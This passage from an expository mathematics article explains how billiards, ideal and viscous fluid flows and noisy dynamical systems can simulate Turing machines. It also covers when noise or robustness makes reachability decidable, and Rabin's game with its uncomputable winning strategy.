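Reading the scanned symbol is harder because its place among the digits depends on k, whereas in Moore's maps it is always next to the dot. For k ≥ 0 it is digit number 2k + 1. Tapes with a 0 in that place and tapes with a 1 there occupy separate intervals, 2 · 4^k in total, each of length 3^(−3k−2). The number of intervals grows from two for k = 0 to more than two million for k = 10.

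Miranda and Ramos therefore use a zigzag wall. Its straight pieces tilt one way over intervals that stand for a 0, sending the particle left, and the other way over intervals that stand for a 1, sending it right. A second piece of wall, parallel to the first, makes the particle travel vertically again, now in one of two corridors depending on the symbol. A slight adjustment to the tilt changes the symbol by moving the particle sideways by 2 · 3^(−3k−2). For instance, replacing the 1 on square 1 with a 0 moves the crossing point from 209/243 to 207/243.

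The layout of the billiard table follows the Turing machine's transition table. Each internal state has a line segment, and the point where the particle crosses it encodes the whole tape and the position of the head. Each transition has a corridor from one state's segment to the next. The corridor's walls deflect the particle so that its position on the next segment encodes the tape and head position after that transition.

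Several corridors may lead to the same state, so their beams have to merge. But two different billiard paths can never become one, because a particle whose velocity is reversed retraces its path. The machine must therefore be reversible, meaning that no two configurations lead to the same next one. Many Turing machines are not. For example, if the adding machine in the first section is in state q3 with a 1 on each side of the head, it may have just filled the gap on the left in state q2 and moved right, or it may have already been in q3 and moved left from the square on the right. No billiard can follow this machine step by step. But Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that every Turing machine has a reversible equivalent, so the restriction excludes no computation. The merging beams of a reversible machine never overlap, and zigzag walls used in reverse can combine them.

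### Undecidable paths and jagged walls

If the machine is universal, a single table can run every program. The particle starts at a rational point on the wall, moving at right angles to the wall, and reaches the segment for the halting state if and only if the program halts. Reachability is therefore undecidable for this table, even when the starting position and direction are known exactly.

Whether the particle's path is periodic is also undecidable, because the path is periodic if and only if the program halts. If the program halts, the particle hits the wall containing the halting segment at right angles, retraces its path to the starting point, hits the wall there at right angles too, and repeats the journey forever. If the program never halts, the path never closes. Miranda and Ramos arrange the machine so that no transition enters its initial state, so a run can never return to its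 starting configuration. Since each configuration has at most one predecessor, a run that entered a cycle would have to return to that configuration.

The drawback of working in the plane is that the table needs zigzag walls. The head can be in infinitely many positions, so each of these walls has infinitely many zigzags, which crowd together at its two ends. Miranda and Ramos can round off the corners, because no tape corresponds to a point in the gaps between the intervals. But the wall keeps switching direction as it approaches each end, and it has no tangent there. A table has finitely many such walls, so it has finitely many of these singular points. The theorem does not cover polygonal tables or tables whose walls are smooth everywhere. The zigzags also shrink very fast. If the unit interval were a metre long, the pieces of wall for k = 10 would be shorter than the width of a proton,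 which raises the question of how a disturbance would affect the computation.

### When the answer is built into the table

There is a much easier way to make an undecidable billiard. Miranda and Ramos imagine a table whose builder already knows, for every input, whether a certain machine halts. The builder places the walls so that the particle goes to one region for inputs on which the machine halts and to another for the rest. Deciding whether the particle reaches the first region is then as hard as the halting problem. But the particle's motion does not compute the answers, because the builder has already put them into the shape of the table.

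To exclude such cases, they set two conditions for a genuine simulation. First, the motion must reproduce every step of the machine. If Φ(s) is the point that stands for configuration s, and Δ(s) is the machine's next configuration, then

φ_τ(s)(Φ(s)) = Φ(Δ(s)),

where φ is the flow and τ(s) is a computable travel time, which may differ from step to step. Second, an algorithm must be able to output the exact coordinates of Φ(s) in finite time.

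An algorithm must be able to write out the starting point's coordinates exactly. If approximations were enough, the plain shift of the previous section would also qualify, although it only reads out a run already recorded in its starting point. An algorithm can approximate that point but can never finish writing out the run. On the billiard table, a starting point is a fraction such as 47/81. The zigzag walls also meet the standard, because their shape follows from a formula in k and the machine's transition table, and they can be built without knowing which programs halt.

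Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, propose a similar requirement for physical systems in general, including cells and brains. They point out that one system can often count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates its states. To keep the translation from doing the computation itself, they suggest that a Turing machine should be able to encode the input and decode the result in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. This limit is stricter than the condition of Miranda and Ramos, which allows any finite time.

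### Steady flows of an ideal fluid

Moore had also asked whether a fluid can compute. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, proved that an ideal fluid can, at least in a suitable space. An ideal fluid has no viscosity and keeps its volume, and its velocity X and pressure p obey the Euler equations:

∂X/∂t + ∇_X X = −∇p, div X = 0.

Their flow is steady, so the velocity at each place never changes. The path of a single drifting particle carries out the computation.

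The construction begins with a reversible universal machine and its generalized shift. Cardona and colleagues extend the shift's map of the Cantor set to a smooth, area-preserving map f of a disc, where f fixes the points near the edge. They then place the disc across a solid ring and make the fluid circulate through the ring. A particle that leaves the disc at a point z returns to it at f(z), so each lap simulates one step of the machine.

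This flow must still satisfy the Euler equations. Etnyre and Ghrist had proved that a large family of flows from contact geometry, a branch of geometry in odd dimensions, are steady Euler flows for a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles in the space. Cardona and colleagues fit their flow into this family. This gives a steady flow on the three-dimensional sphere, with the usual geometry outside a solid ring and a specially chosen geometry inside it, much as the shape of the walls is chosen in a billiard.

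Later results removed some of these limits. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024), by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, presents a Turing complete steady flow in ordinary Euclidean space. Their earlier paper, *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), had already shown that fluids whose velocity changes with time can compute too. There, the state of the computer is the whole pattern of velocities instead of the position of one particle. The space they constructed is finite in extent but may have up to about 10^35 dimensions.

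Wolpert and Korbel do not accept that these fluids emulate a Turing machine in their sense. The fluid papers' definition requires only that the particle enter a certain region if and only if the machine halts. It does not cover the machine's intermediate steps, and knowing that a machine halts does not tell us its output. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it applies less to the flow on the sphere, where each configuration has its own point on the disc and each lap carries out a step. Cardona and colleagues also allow for output in a limited way. The starting point can include a guess at any finite part of the output, and the particle then enters the region only if the machine halts and the guess is right.

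### Adding viscosity

Real fluids have viscosity, which adds a friction term −νΔX to the left side of the first Euler equation, giving the Navier–Stokes equations. Cardona and colleagues found that if their flow on the sphere starts with velocity MX, friction preserves its pattern but slows it exponentially, so that its velocity at time t is MXe^(−νt). Over all future time, a particle travels only as far along its path as the flow X would carry it in time M/ν, which is 100 units when M = 1 and ν = 0.01. The particle therefore completes only finitely many steps of the computation, and although a faster start or lower viscosity raises this number, it remains finite.

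Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, avoided this decay by using a harmonic velocity field, whose divergence and curl are both zero. For such a field ΔX = 0, so the friction term vanishes and the same steady flow solves the equations for every viscosity. As before, a particle returns to a disc once per lap, and each return is one step of a universal machine.

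The method works only in three-dimensional spaces that admit a harmonic flow with no point at rest, which excludes the sphere. Dyhr and colleagues must also change the geometry of the space, and they note that the change is generally not small. Their theorem shows that viscosity does not rule out universal computation. But viscosity has no effect on this particular flow, so the theorem does not settle whether a fluid can compute while viscosity slows it. Dyhr and colleagues say that the question of flows that change with time is still open for the Navier–Stokes equations.

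Much of the interest in fluid computers comes from Tao's suggestion that embedding a computer in a fluid might produce a smooth flow that blows up, or becomes singular, after a finite time. Whether a smooth flow can blow up is a long-standing problem. González-Prieto and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet constructed such a flow this way. The steady flows described here cannot blow up, since they never change over time.

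### Gases and planets

Miranda and Ramos link their theorem to two kinds of natural system, one more strongly than the other. Part of the link to a gas of hard spheres is exact. The positions of all the spheres together form one point in a many-dimensional space, and this point moves as a billiard particle whose walls are the arrangements in which two spheres touch. But the size of the spheres and their container determine the shape of these walls, and Miranda and Ramos do not show that any gas produces a billiard table like theirs.

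The link between billiards and the three-body problem is an analogy, as those who draw it acknowledge. When bodies under gravity repeatedly come close to colliding, their paths approach a chain of simple orbits, joined at the near-collisions by rules that resemble reflection. A list of successive near-collisions then resembles a list of the walls that a billiard particle hits. This resemblance does not prove that three bodies can compute. Cardona and colleagues nevertheless include the stability of an n-body system in a list of undecidable problems, citing a 1990 paper in which Moore says only that such complexity is plausible. A proof would have to encode a universal machine in the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies alone, because a system governed by gravity has no walls or geometry to design.

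## What noise and limited precision change

Moore's maps, the planar billiard and the steady flow on the sphere all fit an unlimited tape into a bounded space by storing it in successive digits of a point's coordinates. The main objection to applying the theorems to physical systems is that nobody can set a physical quantity to infinitely many digits, and small disturbances keep changing the later ones.

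Even a tiny error in a coordinate leaves few cells readable. Suppose a coding in base 3, like the billiard's, stores a 0 or a 1 in each cell, and changing the symbol in cell n changes a coordinate by 2 · 3^(−n). The change is 2/3 for cell 1, about 1.1 × 10^(−15) for cell 32 and less than 4 × 10^(−16) for cell 33. If the coordinate has an error of 10^(−15), which on a table a metre wide is about the radius of a proton, only about 32 cells are readable. Making the error a thousand times smaller adds only six more.

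The error also grows as the system runs. A map like Moore's multiplies the error in one half of the tape by 3 each time it brings the next cell of that half to the head. After 32 such steps in one direction, an error of 10^(−15) is wider than the whole square, and the symbols the machine reads from then on depend on the error.

### Disturbed and robust systems

The same objection arose for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as in a room heated under thermostat control. Reachability is undecidable for many classes of hybrid systems, but Blanc and Bournez (2023) recall in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* that practical verification tools often finished anyway. According to a folk conjecture, the undecidability came from sensitivity to exact values and never occurs in "real" systems. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) proved a precise version of this conjecture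 in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*.

For a map f and a number ε > 0, they define a disturbed system in which each step may err by less than ε. Its paths are all the sequences of points that satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t)‖ < ε

at every step t. Many different paths can now leave the same point, and a target counts as reachable if at least one of them arrives there. A smaller ε allows fewer paths. A system is robust if whatever is reachable for every ε > 0, however small, is also reachable without any disturbance.

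The map f(x) = x, which leaves every point of the interval from 0 to 1 fixed, is not robust. The point 0 never reaches 1 without disturbance, but with disturbance it can move up by almost ε at each step and reach 1 after slightly more than 1/ε steps, however small ε is.

The halving map f(x) = x/2 is less sensitive to disturbances, at least for some questions. Suppose the point starts at 1/2 and the target is everything above 3/4. If ε is at most 1/4, a disturbed step takes any point between 0 and 1/2 to at most 1/4 + ε, which is no more than 1/2. The point therefore never reaches the target, with or without the disturbance.

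### Confirming both answers

Asarin and Bouajjani proved that reachability is decidable for several kinds of robust system, including maps made of finitely many linear pieces on a bounded space. As with the shadowing systems of Delvenne and colleagues, an algorithm can confirm either answer. It confirms a "yes" by following the exact path until it reaches the target. To confirm a "no", it divides the space into finitely many small cubes of side δ and draws an arrow from cube V to cube W if the map sends some point of V to within δ of W. It then checks this finite graph for a chain of arrows from the starting point's cube to the target's cube. If there is none, the system cannot reach the target even with disturbances up to δ.

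The graph may contain chains that no exact path follows, but every chain corresponds to a disturbed path with errors less than Cδ, where the constant C depends on the number of dimensions and on how much the map stretches distances. If the system is robust and the target is unreachable, then for some ε > 0 the target remains unreachable even with disturbances up to ε. Once Cδ is smaller than ε, the graph has no chain to the target. By trying smaller and smaller values of δ, the algorithm therefore eventually confirms that the target is unreachable, without knowing ε.

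A bounded system of this kind therefore cannot be robust if its reachability problem is undecidable. For some starting point and target, the undisturbed system never reaches the target, but arbitrarily small disturbances can make it do so.

For Turing machines, Asarin and Bouajjani let the disturbance change any symbol more than n cells from the head. This corresponds to a small error in the coordinates of Moore's maps, where later digits encode more distant cells. Only the 2n + 1 cells around the head are reliable. With n = 10, a machine with two symbols and five states has 5 · 2^21, or about 10 million, configurations that can be reliably told apart. A machine that halts on every input is robust in this sense, because each run uses finitely many cells and disturbances beyond them have no effect.

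The approach began with Anuj Puri, who studied infinitesimal disturbances of timed automata (finite machines with clocks). According to *Noisy Turing Machines*, Martin Fränzle then applied Puri's noise to hybrid systems and argued that it leads to a kind of "practical decidability".

### When noise reverses the question

Without the assumption of robustness, noise does not make reachability decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani show this by adding a third coordinate, the height, to a map of the plane that simulates a program. The point starts at height 2, and the map leaves its height unchanged. The path stops if it reaches the halting region, and the map sends every point at height 1 or below to the target.

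Without disturbance the point never sinks, so it never reaches the target. A disturbance can lower it by almost ε at each step, so it can reach height 1 after about 1/ε steps unless the program halts first. Suppose the program halts after 1,000 steps. If ε is 0.01, the point can sink far enough in just over 100 steps. If ε is 0.0001, it sinks by less than 0.1 before the program halts, and the path ends in the dead end as long as ε is also small enough to keep the simulation correct. If the program never halts, the point can reach the target for every ε.

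The target is therefore reachable under arbitrarily small disturbances if and only if the program runs forever. Reachability in an exact system is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm that a target is reachable whenever it is. With arbitrarily small disturbances, an algorithm can instead always confirm that a target is unreachable, but not always that it is reachable.

This construction also shows that robustness can be hard to establish. In the exact system, the target is never reachable, whatever the program. Small disturbances make it reachable if and only if the program runs forever, so an algorithm that could always tell whether they do would solve the halting problem. Asarin and Bouajjani end by asking for conditions that guarantee robustness and can be checked from a system's description. For cellular automata, according to *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026), Marsan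 and Sablik proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given statistical equilibrium is stable under uniform disturbances.

The definition of a disturbance also matters. Asarin and Bouajjani contrast their theorem with a result of Henzinger and Raskin, who also allowed small perturbations of a hybrid system's trajectory but defined them slightly differently. Under Henzinger and Raskin's definition, reachability is still undecidable.

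### Precision as memory

Robust systems can be classified by how large a disturbance they tolerate. Blanc and Bournez call a system polynomially robust if there is a fixed polynomial p such that disturbances of size 2^(−p(n)) never change the answer to a question whose description has length n. The number of reliable binary digits needed to answer such a question therefore grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

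They proved that reachability for such systems is in PSPACE if the space is bounded and the map is quick to compute and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on running time.

The proof again uses a graph of small regions, but there are too many regions to list. Dividing a region of area 1 in the plane into squares with side 2^(−100) gives 2^200 squares, or about 10^60, though the address of each square takes only 200 bits. To find out whether a chain of at most 2^t arrows leads from square u to square v, the algorithm tries every square w as a halfway point. For each w, it checks whether a chain of at most 2^(t−1) arrows leads from u to w, and then whether another leads from w to v. The second check can reuse the memory from the first,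 so the algorithm only has to store one unfinished check for each level of halving. With 200 levels and three addresses per level, this takes about 15 kilobytes, but the running time would be far too long to be practical.

Reachability in polynomially robust systems was already known to belong to PSPACE. Blanc (2026) adds the matching lower bound in the preprint *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, meaning that every other problem in PSPACE can be quickly translated into it. A fast general method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in PSPACE, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

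To prove this, Blanc encodes a Turing machine that uses only S cells as a point moving under a smooth map. The coding is in base 4, but it uses only the digits 1 and 3 for symbols and 0 for blanks, so any two different configurations are at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart. When the head moves right, the error in the right half of the tape grows by a factor of 4 and the error in the left half shrinks by the same factor. A move to the left does the opposite. Because the head always stays within S cells, these factors never build up beyond 4^S. If each step adds an error of at most e, the total error after t steps is at most

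(t + 1) · 4^S · e.

A machine that halts using S cells may take exponentially many steps, but this raises the precision needed by only a number of binary digits proportional to S. In Blanc's proof, about nine binary digits of precision per cell, plus a constant, keep the error smaller than the gaps between configurations. At that rate, the proof guarantees at most five cells of memory when a disturbance of 10^(−15), or about 2^(−50), occurs at every step. This is far fewer than the 32 cells readable from a point at rest. The proof's allowance is generous, so a real system might do better.

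The proof does not extend to a machine with unlimited tape. As S grows, the gap between configurations shrinks towards zero, so no fixed disturbance is small enough for every S. If the system is assumed to be robust, the problem is no longer undecidable, but the lower bound on its difficulty still holds.

### Random noise and long-run statistics

The errors considered so far are worst-case, since a target counts as reachable if any sequence of small errors leads to it. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied random errors instead. At each step, the system moves from x to f(x) and then jumps to a random point within distance ε of f(x). They asked how often the system visits each region in the long run, once it has settled into a statistical equilibrium. This is like asking for the usual spread of temperatures on 1 September, which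 is much easier to answer than whether it will rain next Wednesday.

Without noise, even these statistics can be uncomputable. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2011 result that for some computable systems on a line, no algorithm can calculate any equilibrium distribution. They prove that with noise, if the space is bounded and the map is computable, then for almost every noise level ε an algorithm can calculate all the basic equilibrium distributions (those that do not split into simpler ones) to any accuracy.

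Roughly speaking, noise helps because it blurs any detail much finer than ε. This destroys any computation encoded in the later digits, so a finite table of probabilities for moving from one small region to another describes the system well.

They also bound the computation time when the noisy system has only one equilibrium distribution and the map is quick to compute. Calculating that distribution to within α takes time that grows as a fixed power of 1/α, so every extra decimal digit multiplies the time by a constant factor. If the noise follows a bell curve and the map meets a further technical condition, calculating the distribution at scales finer than the noise takes much less time, growing only as a power of the number of digits, because the distribution at those scales depends mainly on the smooth shape of the noise rather than on the map.

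Noise thus makes the next few steps harder to predict and the long-run statistics easier to predict. But these statistics describe the noisy system, which soon stops following the original program, so they do not help determine whether that program would have halted.

Braverman and colleagues suggest that, in general, a noisy system computes as much as a machine with M bits of memory, where 2^M is roughly the number of states that one can still tell apart despite the noise. They also conjecture that noise always removes uncomputable behaviour from systems with finitely many dimensions.

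### Uncomputability that survives disturbance

Graça and Zhong (2023), in *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems*, give a three-dimensional example that survives small errors. Their map represents each configuration of a universal Turing machine by three whole numbers, so different configurations are at least one unit apart, however long the tape is. If a point is within 1/4 of a configuration, one step of the map takes it near the next configuration and multiplies its error by a factor λ < 1. With λ = 1/2, for example, the map could tolerate a new error of up to 1/8 at every step forever, because an error of 1/4 would shrink to 1/8 and the new error would bring it back to at most 1/4.

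The halting configuration is a stable resting point, and no algorithm can draw its basin of attraction to arbitrary accuracy. Graça and Zhong prove that the same is true of every map close enough to theirs. They also construct a smooth differential equation with this property. The conjecture of Braverman and colleagues therefore seems to need a restriction to bounded spaces, which their theorem about noise already has.

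The drawback of this coding is that its numbers have no upper limit. Blanc and Bournez point out that codings by whole numbers need arbitrarily large ones, while codings in a bounded space must place some different configurations arbitrarily close together. Neither kind of coding therefore gives a physical particle unlimited memory. With whole numbers, if one unit were a centimetre, a tape with 30 decimal digits could put the point outside the observable universe.

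Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, consider a bounded space where the permitted error may depend on the configuration. Each configuration is represented by a region of points, and these regions may become arbitrarily small. Under this weaker requirement, they construct a smooth map of a disc that simulates a universal machine.

No area-preserving map can meet even this requirement. To simulate a machine that adds 1 to a number forever, the map would need a separate region for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and would have to send each region into the next. Because the map preserves area, no region could be smaller than the one before it, and infinitely many such regions do not fit in a disc. This excludes the steady flow on the sphere by Cardona and colleagues, which uses an area-preserving map. The argument also applies to the planar billiard, because the motion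 of a billiard particle preserves volume in the space of its positions and directions.

Cotler and Rezchikov also show that no structurally stable map, meaning one whose overall pattern of motion survives any small enough change to the rule, can simulate a universal machine in their sense. They conjecture that a typical smooth map cannot either. For differential equations on a disc in the plane, Graça and Zhong show that an algorithm can compute the basins of attraction of every structurally stable system. Any other system on the disc has structurally stable ones arbitrarily close to it. The uncomputable cases in the plane are therefore exceptional, though an engineer cannot tell from this whether a particular system is one of them.

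### Finite memory and practical limits

The objection about fine digits does not apply to ordinary digital computers. A digital circuit stores each bit in a separate part and keeps pushing its voltage back towards one of two values, so small errors do not accumulate. Adding memory requires more parts, but not more precise ones. Braverman and colleagues accept that such a computer is robust, and reconcile this with their conjecture by pointing out that unlimited storage would need an unlimited number of parts, so the system would have infinitely many dimensions.

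A digital computer has finite memory. With n bits, it has at most 2^n states. Like a cellular automaton with a fixed number of cells, it must eventually repeat a state if it receives no input from outside, so running it for 2^n steps shows whether it halts. Counting the steps takes only about n extra bits. Questions about inputs are also decidable, because they concern paths in a finite graph.

A system with 32 bits has about 4.3 billion states, which an ordinary laptop can count through in minutes. With 300 bits it has about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a gigabyte of memory, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits. When space is divided into cubes, the number of cubes grows similarly as dimensions are added. A grid with 1,000 divisions along each axis has a million squares in the plane, but 10^30 cubes in ten dimensions. These questions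 are decidable in principle, but checking every state would take far too long, and the PSPACE results give reason to doubt that any general method is much faster.

The halting problem is undecidable again if the amount of memory is not fixed in advance. A program halts on an unlimited tape if and only if it halts on some finite length of tape, since a run that halts uses only finitely many cells. An algorithm can decide whether a program halts within a given length of tape, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether some finite length is enough.

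## Rabin's game and its uncomputable winning strategy

In *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957), Michael Rabin described a game that the second player can always win, although no program can play a winning strategy. The players choose only whole numbers and the game ends after three moves, so limited precision is not an obstacle. Suppes (1958) summarised the proof in a short review.

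### Three moves

Before the game starts, both players know a computable function g, which turns each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … into another such number. The game then goes as follows:

1. Player I chooses a number i.
2. Player II sees i and chooses a number j.
3. Player I sees j and chooses a number k.

Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise player II wins. A referee only has to compute g(k) and compare it with the sum.

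Let G be the set of values that g takes. If i + j is in G, player I can find a winning k by computing g(0), g(1), g(2), ... until the sum turns up. If i + j is outside G, every k loses. Player II therefore needs to make the sum a safe number, meaning one outside G. Since j cannot be negative, the safe number must be at least as large as i. If there are infinitely many safe numbers, one is always large enough, so player II can win whatever i is.

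For many functions g, a program can do this. If g(k) = k², the safe numbers are those that are not squares, so if player I chooses i = 16, player II can choose j = 1. More generally, if G is decidable, a program can test i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on until it finds a safe number.

Player II can have a computable winning strategy even when G is undecidable. For example, suppose that G contains exactly the numbers 2p for which program number p halts on input p. G is then undecidable, but player II can win by making the sum odd. To rule out all such strategies, Rabin used a simple set, which is a semi-decidable set whose complement is infinite but contains no infinite semi-decidable subset. No program can print an endless list of different numbers that are all outside a simple set. Poonen credits Emil Post with the first proof that simple sets exist, in 1944.

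### Building a simple set

We can number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and let W_e be the set of numbers that program e ever prints. Every semi-decidable set is W_e for some e. Post's idea was to take one number of suitable size from each W_e that contains one.

An algorithm runs all the programs side by side, as in the listing of halting programs in the first section. The first time program e prints a number greater than 2e, the algorithm puts that number into G and ignores program e from then on. If the first five programs behaved as follows, they would put three numbers into G:

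| Program e | Numbers it prints | 2e | Number it puts into G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, … | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 4 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | none | 8 | none |

G is semi-decidable because the algorithm lists its members. We can define g to follow the order of this list, so that g(0) is the first number listed, g(1) is the second, and so on.

Every infinite W_e contains an element of G, because program e eventually prints a number greater than 2e, and the first such number goes into G.

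There are also infinitely many numbers outside G. Program e only contributes a number greater than 2e, so only programs 0 to n − 1 can contribute numbers from 0 to 2n. Each contributes at most one number, so at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n are outside G.

Only a few programs determine whether a particular number is safe. For 5, these are programs 0, 1 and 2. In the table, programs 0 and 1 have already made their contributions, so 5 is safe unless program 2 prints it after 3, 1 and 4. As long as program 2 keeps running, waiting cannot rule that out.

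### Why no program can play for player II

Suppose a program could compute a winning reply w(i) to every opening i. Another program could then print

0 + w(0), 1 + w(1), 2 + w(2), …

Every number on this list would be safe, and the list would contain infinitely many different numbers because i + w(i) is at least i. Its numbers would therefore form an infinite semi-decidable set outside G, which is impossible because G is simple. So player II has a winning strategy but no computable one.

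For any single opening, however, some program prints a correct reply. One safe number t works for every opening i up to t, since player II can reply with j = t − i. A program that stores one safe number above a billion can therefore handle the first billion openings. Player II would have a computable winning strategy if the rules set an upper limit on i, but without a limit, no program answers every opening correctly.

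Mathematical proof cannot always identify a winning reply either. If a program can list a formal system's axioms and the system proves nothing false about G, a search through its proofs would list every number that it proves to be safe. Because G is simple, this list is finite. If player I opens with a large enough number, player II still has winning replies, but the system cannot prove that any of them wins.

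A game with computable rules that always has a winner can lack a computable winning strategy only if it has at least three moves. If the first player can win a two-move game, the winning strategy is a single number, so it is computable. If the second player can win, a program can find a winning reply to any opening by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking each reply against the rules. This search fails in Rabin's game because player I moves again after player II's reply, so player II would have to check infinitely many values of k.

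Poonen compares Rabin's game with a family of one-move games. For each program p, player A chooses a number x and wins if p halts within x steps. A can win exactly when p halts, so no algorithm can decide for every p who wins. Robot games are undecidable in the same sense. But whenever A can win one of Poonen's games, some program can print a winning number, whereas no program can compute a winning strategy for player II in Rabin's game.

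### Exploiting a fixed strategy

Suppes reports a second result of Rabin's, about repeated play. If player II uses the same computable strategy in every game, player I can find a way to win after finitely many games. Suppes does not give the proof, but we can reconstruct one.

Let w be player II's strategy. Since w is computable, it cannot always win, so i + w(i) is in G for some opening i. Player I opens the first game with 0, the next with 1, and so on, recording each reply and finishing with any k. After n games, player I computes g(0), …, g(n − 1) and checks whether any of them equals one of the n sums i + w(i) found so far. Player I eventually finds i and k with g(k) = i + w(i), and from then on wins every game by opening with that i and finishing with that k.

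If player I knows the program behind w, they can find a winning opening by calculation, without the practice games. Let e be the number of the program that prints 0 + w(0), 1 + w(1), 2 + w(2), … in order. By the construction of G, the first number on this list greater than 2e is in G, so the opening that produces it wins. That opening is no larger than 2e + 1, because the sum for 2e + 1 is itself greater than 2e. If e is 1,000, one of the openings from 0 to 2,001 wins.

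Without this knowledge, player I cannot set a limit on the number of practice games in advance, because player II's program may contain a table of correct replies long enough to cover any given number of games. Player I's method also depends on player II repeating a mistake. If player II changes a reply after losing, or chooses replies at random, the i and k that player I found may not win again.

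### Drawing a reply at random

Random play can do surprisingly well in Rabin's game. The following estimate is our own. Suppose we change Post's construction so that program e contributes the first number it prints above 10e, instead of 2e. By the same argument, G is still a simple set, but it is sparser. Only programs with 10e < N can contribute numbers up to N, so G contains at most (N + 9)/10 such numbers.

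After the opening i, suppose player II draws j at random from the R numbers 0, 1, …, R − 1, each with the same probability. The sum is then at most i + R − 1, and the chance that it lies in G is at most

(i + R + 8)/(10R) = 1/10 + (i + 8)/(10R).

If R is much larger than i, this is close to one tenth. For i = 1,000 and R = 1,000,000, player II wins with probability at least 89.98%. No program can win after every opening without randomness, but a program with a source of random numbers can play this way against every opening. Player I cannot reduce its chance of winning below this bound by any amount of calculation or practice.

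We can make G even sparser by using 2^e as the threshold. Then G contains at most 20 numbers up to 1,001,000, and in the same example player II loses at most 20 times in a million.

These odds depend on which simple set is used. With the threshold 10e, player II can always name a finite group of numbers that includes at least one safe number. For example, at most 112 of the numbers up to 1,112 are in G, so at least one of the 113 numbers from 1,000 to 1,112 is safe, though player II may not know which. Post also constructed "hypersimple" sets, for which no algorithm can produce an endless series of non-overlapping finite groups that each include a number outside the set.

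If G is hypersimple, no random method gives player II at least a 1% chance of winning after every opening move. Suppose one did. For each opening move i, we could compute a finite group of sums that together account for more than 99% of the draws, so at least one number in the group would be safe. By choosing each new i larger than all the numbers in the earlier groups, we could produce an endless series of non-overlapping groups, each containing a safe number. No such computable series exists when G is hypersimple. The same argument works for any fixed chance above zero.

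### Games played with polynomials

Rabin's function g has to run every program in turn, which makes his game look artificial. James P. Jones found games with the same property whose rules are ordinary algebra, and he describes them in *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games* (1991). The players take turns choosing non-negative whole numbers for the variables of a polynomial P with integer coefficients. The player who moves last wants P to equal zero, and the other player wants it to be nonzero.

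The connection with Rabin's game is a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. For every semi-decidable set G there is a polynomial D such that n is in G exactly when D(n, x₁, …, x_m) = 0 for some non-negative whole numbers x₁, …, x_m. We can therefore replace Rabin's condition g(k) = i + j with

D(i + j, x₁, …, x_m) = 0,

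where player I chooses the x's one at a time and player II's moves in between have no effect. This takes more moves, but a referee now needs only addition and multiplication.

Sadovnikov, in a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, reproduces a polynomial that Jones published in 1982. In the game based on it, each player chooses 13 numbers, and the player who wants the polynomial to equal zero has a winning strategy but no computable one. Jones also proved that games of six moves can lack a computable winning strategy for either player. With four moves, there may be no winning strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. With two moves, deciding whether the first player can win is NP-complete, so a fast general method for deciding this would lead to fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

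Sadovnikov also gives a short game in which the winner is hard to identify for a different reason. Alexander chooses the numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃, Xerxes chooses x₁, x₂ and x₃, and they alternate, with Alexander going first. Xerxes wins if

(x₁ + a₂)² + 1 = (x₂ + 2)(x₃ + 2).

The right side is always a product of two numbers greater than 1, so Alexander wins if he can make the left side prime. If x₁ = 11, for example, he can choose a₂ = 3, since 14² + 1 = 197 is prime. If there are infinitely many primes of the form k² + 1, Alexander can always do this. If there are only finitely many, Xerxes can choose x₁ so large that the left side is never prime, and then factor it.

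When Sadovnikov wrote, it was still an open question whether there are infinitely many such primes. But unlike in Rabin's game, the winner has a computable strategy either way. Alexander's strategy is to search for a prime, and Xerxes's is to start with one fixed number and then factor.

### Best replies when nobody wins or loses

Economists usually study games with payoffs rather than a single winner. They often solve these games by backward induction, which works out the best last move in every position, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward Induction Solutions*, set out to simplify Rabin's result and found a two-move game that no program can solve by backward induction.

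Player 1 chooses a number x, and player 2 sees it and chooses a number y. Each player then receives a penalty, a whole number from 0 upwards, and tries to keep it as small as possible. Player 2's penalty is 0 if y encodes a complete record of program x halting on input x, and 1 otherwise. A program can compute this penalty by checking the record step by step. Player 2 always has a best reply, because the possible penalties include a smallest one.

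Suppose a program could compute a best reply to every x. We could then find out whether program x halts on input x by computing the reply and checking whether it encodes a halting run. If it does not, no such run exists, because player 2's best reply would have encoded one to avoid the penalty. The program would therefore solve the halting problem.

Two moves are enough here because player 2 must also play as well as possible after openings where a penalty of 1 is unavoidable. In a two-move game that player 2 can always win, the search for a winning reply always ends, but in Tashiro's game the search for a reply with penalty 0 never ends if program x runs forever. Tashiro also proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given pair of moves is the outcome of a given backward induction solution. He leaves open whether player 1 could learn to exploit a fixed computable strategy in this game,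 since Rabin's argument depends on every game having a winner and a loser.

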